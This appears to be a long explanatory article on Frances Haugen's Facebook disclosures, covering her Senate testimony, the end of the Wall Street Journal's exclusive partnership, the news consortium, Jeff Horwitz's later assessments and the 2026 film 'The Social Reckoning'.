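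Haugen appeared on 60 Minutes on 3 October, and the Journal published Horwitz's profile of her at the same time. She told the interviewer, Scott Pelley, that Facebook repeatedly chose its own interests over the public's, but she also said, "No one at Facebook is malevolent." Clegg had gone on CNN eight hours earlier to respond in advance. According to Poynter, he called it "ludicrous" to blame social media for the 6 January attack on the Capitol. He also told CNN's Stelter that comparing Facebook to a tobacco company was "profoundly false", because people use its apps to exchange views and experiences.

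### The Senate hearing

Senators were interested in Instagram before the Journal's series. In August 2021, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about children's safety on the app. Blumenthal later said that Facebook had "dodged, ducked, sidetracked". After their letter, the Journal published the kind of research the senators had asked about.

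On 27 September, Facebook said it was pausing work on Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13. Three days later, the subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, who insisted the research was "not a bombshell". Michigan Public (2021) reported that senators wanted more than a pause, and that Facebook promised not to retaliate against the whistleblower for appearing before the Senate.

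Haugen testified on 5 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), shows how much the Instagram story had shaped the hearing. Its title and many of the questions were about children, a subject on which Republicans and Democrats could agree. Haugen accepted the platform they gave her, though she had never worked on child safety and said so repeatedly. She kept returning to Ethiopia, where she said Facebook's safety systems supported only two of six languages. A year later in Miami, she insisted that the disclosures were not about teenage mental health at all.

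With the focus on children, a misleading number also went unchallenged. Ted Cruz said that 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users "traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram". Haugen called this an accurate description of the documents she had read. But Horwitz had told Gross that the finding concerned young women who had recently thought about suicide or self-harm, a much smaller group than all users.

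Haugen mainly wanted outsiders to be able to see how Facebook worked. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she compared the existing arrangement to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. At the hearing, she asked for a federal oversight body where people with experience like hers could work for a time, and for independent researchers to have access to data in a form that protected users' privacy. She would have let Facebook keep its research private for a year or 18 months at most.

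She also wanted Congress to change Section 230 to make companies responsible for what their algorithms promoted. She distinguished this from liability for everything users wrote, over which companies have less control. She favoured showing posts mostly in chronological order and adding small obstacles, such as making people open a link before resharing it. She suggested a minimum age of 16 or 18 for users.

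Unlike many of Facebook's critics, Haugen opposed breaking up the company. She argued that advertisers would follow Instagram, leaving Facebook just as dangerous in poorer countries but with less money for safety. She offered only her experience at Pinterest to support her prediction about advertisers.

During the questioning, Maria Cantwell asked Haugen why Zuckerberg had declined in April 2020 to remove a part of the ranking system that spread harmful posts if removing it would reduce MSI, even in countries at risk of violence. Haugen answered that she and Horwitz had sat down with the minutes and "struggled with this". Their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI, though she stressed that this was only their interpretation. By her account, Horwitz also helped her interpret some of the evidence.

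While Haugen was still testifying, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone wrote that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic". Blackburn read his message aloud and invited him to testify under oath. Stone was right about Haugen's job, but the research was Facebook's own, and the company could have released all of it if she had misread it. His objection was stronger against her account of executives' motives, which she had pieced together from notes of meetings she did not attend.

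Zuckerberg replied that evening in a post of about 1,300 words. He wrote that the testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know", and that it made no sense to accuse Facebook of promoting anger for profit, because advertisers did not want their adverts beside angry content. He may be right about advertisers, but he didn't address the internal finding that the 2018 ranking change had rewarded anger. Facebook also said it wanted Congress to write new rules for the internet, but it did not take up Haugen's proposal for a regulator that could demand its data.

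## How did the exclusive partnership end, and how has Horwitz judged it since?

On 7 October 2021, two days after Haugen testified to the Senate, a communications firm working with her invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a Zoom call. Journalists from rival newsrooms had also joined, and the group grew to include 17 other American outlets. Haugen offered them all redacted copies of her documents, on condition that nobody published before a date the group would set. "This is a little awkward," said Jason Dean, one of the Journal's editors, according to the Ben Smith column that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The Journal's team left the call early.

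The Journal continued its series, which had reached 14 parts by the start of November, but it no longer had exclusive access to the documents.

### Why Haugen brought in other newsrooms

In the Miami conversation that Hendrix transcribed, Horwitz asked Haugen why she had concluded that one newspaper could not do what she wanted. She answered that she had asked from the beginning for outlets in other languages to see the documents. In July 2021, she proposed that the Journal keep its exclusive in English while an international consortium published elsewhere. About a week later, her partner slipped in a shower and had a bleed in his frontal lobe. She spent the next month with him while the injury made him irrational and belligerent, and the plan made little progress before the series began.

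Many reporters felt slighted at not getting the documents, and after Haugen went public, her press advisers warned that if she kept shutting them out, "they're going to make you the story". Horwitz started to object in Miami ("I always thought that was...") but did not finish the sentence.

Haugen wanted to reach other countries, so a group of European outlets worked in parallel, and she planned to share the documents with publications in India and the Middle East. But the 17 American outlets were included mainly because of the advisers' warning.

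Horwitz had some grounds for doubting the advisers' warning, since Haugen would leave some outlets out however many she admitted. The Information asked to join, and a participant told it that the group was not taking new members. On 22 October it published an article about Haugen's media strategy, the kind of attention the advisers had hoped to avoid. Still, the warning had some merit, because more than a dozen large newsrooms would probably have examined Haugen much harder if she had been the only new thing they had to report on.

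Haugen was also dissatisfied with the Journal's coverage. She told the consortium that the paper could have published more from the documents, especially about countries where English is not the main language. She had given the Journal permission to publish them in full. Horwitz confirmed this in Miami, adding only that full publication was "not something the Journal wished to do".

He gave no reason, but there are possible reasons. The files named employees who had never agreed to appear in a newspaper, and competitors could have searched them for stories the Journal had not yet written. The paper did post six of the Instagram research documents in late September 2021. Much of the material later came out in redacted form, which removed most of the privacy problem. Gizmodo began posting redacted documents in 2022, and a Harvard team led by Professor Latanya Sweeney opened a searchable archive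 in 2023.

### The embargo

The consortium's reporters coordinated on Slack, in a group that Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic named "Apparently we're a consortium now". They planned to publish on Monday 25 October. The Journal suggested they use its "Facebook Files" label, but Mike Isaac of The New York Times objected that this would give a competitor free advertising. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer proposed "The Leftovers". Most outlets chose "The Facebook Papers".

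The embargo broke down on the Friday afternoon, three days early. A Times reporter told the group that his paper was about to publish an article on Facebook's conduct before the 6 January riot, using documents it had obtained before the consortium existed. The rules allowed this, but NBC News responded by publishing its own story. Brandy Zadrozny of NBC apologised to the others on Slack, explaining that her editor saw no reason to follow rules that did not bind the Times.

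Larger collaborations have held together better. For the Panama Papers, a leak of more than 11 million documents about offshore finance, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had hundreds of reporters read one another's stories on a secure server before publishing. Journalists ran that project, whereas Haugen's publicists brought together her consortium of competitors, which had no common editor.

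Gerard Ryle, who directs the International Consortium, told Smith that journalists cannot let a source dictate the story. Smith had looked into whether Haugen was doing that and found little sign of it. The broken embargo also suggests that she was not directing the outlets, which could not agree on a publication date for one more weekend. But they published many stories within a few days, whereas Horwitz and Haugen had originally discussed a slow release so that readers could take in one subject at a time.

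### Who was behind her?

Haugen's sudden prominence made some people suspicious. The Journal's opinion page, which is separate from the newsroom that produced the series, accused her of seeking to censor political speech. It called it "notable" that Bill Burton, a former aide to Barack Obama, seemed to have "midwifed" her appearance. Burton had founded the firm that arranged the Zoom call. On an earnings call that autumn, Zuckerberg described "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents" (quoted in Cremona, 2026, *The Bear star explains which aspect of The Social Reckoning true story*).

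"Coordinated" fairly described the consortium, but it would be misleading to apply the word to the leak itself. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had volunteered as Haugen's lawyer, told Smith that he brought Burton in in September, after the Journal's reporting was under way. Haugen had stopped copying documents in May, so unless Lessig was wrong by several months, Burton could have influenced how she presented the material but not which documents she took.

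Haugen's funding is less clear. Politico reported that she was getting help from groups backed by Pierre Omidyar, the eBay co-founder and critic of big technology companies. She replied that she lived on her own money and accepted their help only for travel and similar expenses. But Politico also reported that one of the groups, Luminate, was handling her press and government relations in Europe, which goes well beyond travel expenses. Omidyar's groups started working with her in October 2021, so they can't have prompted the leak, but they did help publicize her message.

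Horwitz told Smith there was "zero evidence whatsoever in my mind of any other entity being involved". He is a good witness on this point because he had been in contact with Haugen throughout the copying and, after the dispute over her lawyers and the 60 Minutes material, had little reason to protect the people around her.

Horwitz and Haugen agreed in Miami that arguing over which posts to delete was a dead end. Haugen still holds this view. In an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026), she argued that the danger lies in how platforms are designed, not in bad speech.

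Smith also criticised the Journal for a podcast episode that presented Haugen as poised, incisive and intensely moral, which he called "white-glove treatment of a treasured source". Horwitz answered that after much reporting he agreed with the description. That defends the episode's accuracy, but Smith was also questioning its independence. Horwitz could not really settle that himself, because he owed Haugen the biggest story of his career and was badly placed to judge her character. If the Journal was gentle with Haugen, it gained little by it, because she brought in rival outlets four days after it published her profile.

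### Horwitz's account in *Broken Code*

Horwitz criticized the arrangement weeks after it ended. On 1 November 2021, in the talk that Harvard reported, he said that "Frances Haugen talking to me is not a functional system" for learning about such a widely used platform. He said that he and Haugen had aimed to update the public's understanding of Facebook, not "necessarily" to offer solutions. Haugen had given the Senate a list of solutions four weeks earlier. This difference probably made the split more likely, since a campaigner wants coverage in as many outlets as possible, while a newspaper wants to publish first.

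Horwitz's book *Broken Code* came out on 14 November 2023, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House. He told Hendrix that the book began with the unredacted documents, whose authors he could trace by name. The consortium's reporters had only redacted copies, so they could not do this as easily. He also wanted to know how the research had come to exist, since nobody would write such things expecting outsiders to read them.

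In 2017, Facebook's data scientists proposed "Sparing Sharing", a change that would have reduced the reach of posts favoured by people who posted hundreds of times a day. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief lobbyist in Washington, objected that it would hurt conservative publishers most. *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024) retells the book's account of the meeting, in which Zuckerberg listened for ten minutes, ordered staff to cut the change's weight by 80 per cent and told them not to bring him anything like it again. Horwitz might have found the proposal in a research note, but he probably needed people to tell him how the meeting went. Kaplan's objection is the best reply to Haugen's argument about design, because a rule that ignores a post's content can still affect one political side more than the other.

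Haugen is a smaller figure in the book than in the newspaper series. Her leak comes near the end, after long chapters on the employees who did the research. But Horwitz gives her motive more bluntly than she gave it to the Senate. In a passage quoted by the New York Journal of Books, she argues that unless Facebook changed course, its products "would kill a lot of people".

Barrett's main criticism is that Horwitz doesn't examine Facebook's decision to outsource most of its content reviewing to cheaper companies. Horwitz was following research that Facebook's own staff had posted on Workplace, and contract reviewers were unlikely to have written much of it, which may partly explain the omission.

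Horwitz still admires Haugen. He told Silverberg (2024), in *The Failures of Facebook*, that most whistleblowers burn out, leave their jobs angrily or lose them, and only then decide to talk. He found it very unusual that she had started out convinced that she could not live with herself if she did nothing. In Miami, he also said that things "definitely got tense between us" and conceded that he had been pushing her while she copied documents. He raised both subjects voluntarily in front of an audience, which makes his account more candid than simple praise, but he has never publicly explained exactly what went wrong in September and October 2021.

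### What changed, and what did not

When Hendrix asked about the effects in 2023, Horwitz could name one change at the company. He said Facebook had called off Instagram Kids, then corrected himself to "paused". The regulation American politicians had promised had not arrived. He had heard that Europe's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, was having some influence.

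He was most positive about former employees. In 2017, he said, a regulator looking for someone to explain how reshared posts spread would have found nobody. By 2023 he could name a dozen people who could do so precisely. Some had founded organisations such as the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who have worked on platform safety. The leak had helped by weakening the hold of non-disclosure agreements. Facebook had also contributed by training these people, ignoring much of their advice and then laying many of them off.

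More people could now explain the old research, but the same change did harm inside the company, where fewer people were producing any. When asked in November 2021 whether employees could still feel comfortable raising such questions internally, Horwitz answered, "Probably not." He told Silverberg that Facebook laid off integrity staff partly because it saw them as a "fifth column".

By early 2024 Horwitz was gloomier. At the talk that Harvard Magazine covered, he said the company "gets publicly shellacked, and then — nothing happens", which he found "deeply depressing". He thought it was worth recording how the platforms worked even if nothing changed, just as it is worth knowing how the printing press may have contributed to decades of war in Europe. By then he had turned to child safety, which he called "a better hill to fight on" because it raised fewer arguments about free speech.

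Horwitz's judgment of federal law has held up well. In 2024 he was lukewarm about the prospects of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps against harms such as bullying and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it that July by 91 votes to 3, but the House let it lapse. Haugen had heard in Miami that a bill to give researchers access to platforms' data was very close to passing, but it failed as well. Meta instead reduced outside access in August 2024 by closing CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders had used to see which posts were spreading. In October 2026, Marthoz (2026) wrote in *The Social Reckoning. Assessing its lessons for journalism* that the companies had still escaped strict and effective rules. Meta does not appear to have revived Instagram Kids.

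The courts are the exception. *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen’s story, not Mark Zuckerberg’s* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Meta reached an $18 billion settlement in August 2026 over harm to children's mental health. That is about half a year's profit, based on the $35 billion to $40 billion a year that Haugen cited in Miami. The settlement makes it hard to accept Cadwalladr's (2026) claim, in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that "less than nothing" has happened to hold the company to account. She has a much better case if she means that Congress has not changed how Facebook works.

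It is uncertain how much of the settlement is due to Haugen, because her documents helped to start the state investigations but other evidence followed. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant, went public through Horwitz's reporting in 2023. He had run a survey in which one in eight users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Horwitz's judgement that "nothing happens" was fair when he made it but is now too bleak, partly because of his own later work.

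Haugen's further claim to have helped bring about Europe's new whistleblower laws looks doubtful. She said in Miami that she was proudest of these laws, which she linked to her testimony, but the European Union had adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, when she had been at Facebook for only a few months. At most, she may have encouraged some of the countries that were late in putting it into national law.

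### Sophie Zhang's earlier leak

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook, went public with internal evidence before Haugen did. She lost her job in September 2020 and left a long farewell memo, which soon reached BuzzFeed News. In April 2021 she told her story to The Guardian under her own name. She had found that an administrator of the Honduran president's page was also running hundreds of fake pages to make the president look popular. Facebook took almost a year to remove them after she reported them. She also said that Azerbaijan's ruling party used fake pages to harass its critics. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities.

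Zhang's disclosures received serious coverage but had far less effect than the Facebook Files. She said she was willing to testify to Congress, but it does not appear to have called her. A British parliamentary committee heard from her on 18 October 2021, a week before it heard from Haugen.

The difference may reflect the subjects of the two leaks as well as how they were handled. Haugen had a long newspaper series, a prime-time interview, complaints to the SEC and professional publicists, while Zhang had much less of this. But Haugen also had research on American teenagers, whereas Zhang's evidence came mostly from her own work and concerned politics in countries that few American voters think about.

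Haugen's leak is a better test because the Journal handled all of its subjects in much the same way. The paper's stories about Instagram led to a Senate hearing within weeks, but its reporting on traffickers abroad and on anti-Muslim content in India, which was closer to Zhang's material, had much less effect in Washington. So the subject probably mattered at least as much as the publicity.

Handling did matter earlier, because Horwitz's questions helped lead Haugen to look beyond her own field. If she had copied only her own team's documents, her leak would have looked much more like Zhang's. The consortium can't have caused the main results, because Facebook paused Instagram Kids and the Senate heard Haugen before the other outlets had published anything from their copies.

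Haugen said in Miami that she felt "kind of guilty" about whistleblowers modelling themselves on her, because she did not think her route had been ideal. According to Hinchliffe, Haugen has recently been supporting whistleblowers at AI companies.

### The film

Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* opened on 9 October 2026, with Mikey Madison as Haugen and Jeremy Allen White as Horwitz. Connor notes in *Facebook whistleblower* that Haugen consulted on the film. She told Cadwalladr that it is "inspired by" what happened, not "based on" it, and that much of it is "a little Hollywoodified".

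Haugen's main correction concerns the timeline. The film interweaves her disclosures with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but she went public about nine months later. She and Horwitz had, however, already been in contact for a month when the attack happened. The film also compresses the copying. Haugen said she probably got at least half of the material out in a couple of weeks, which would be roughly 800 pages a day if the total was 22,000.

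Horwitz, who now works at Reuters and has won a Pulitzer Prize there for later reporting on Meta, does not seem to have commented publicly on the film's accuracy. White and Madison chose not to meet the people they were playing, according to Scott (2026), in *The Social Reckoning Stars Explain Why They Decided Not To Meet*, so White's performance is not evidence of what Horwitz thinks. Sony Pictures lists Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who became one of the company's best-known critics, as an executive producer, and he is also a character in the film. Marthoz watched the film for lessons about Horwitz's methods and the protection of sources, but the script is a poor guide to either because it is lightly fictional.

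Haugen's other reservation is that Sorkin left out Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer at the time. Haugen told Hinchliffe that Sandberg was the executive who had to deal with Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and that without her the film has no natural way to show the harm Facebook did outside the United States.
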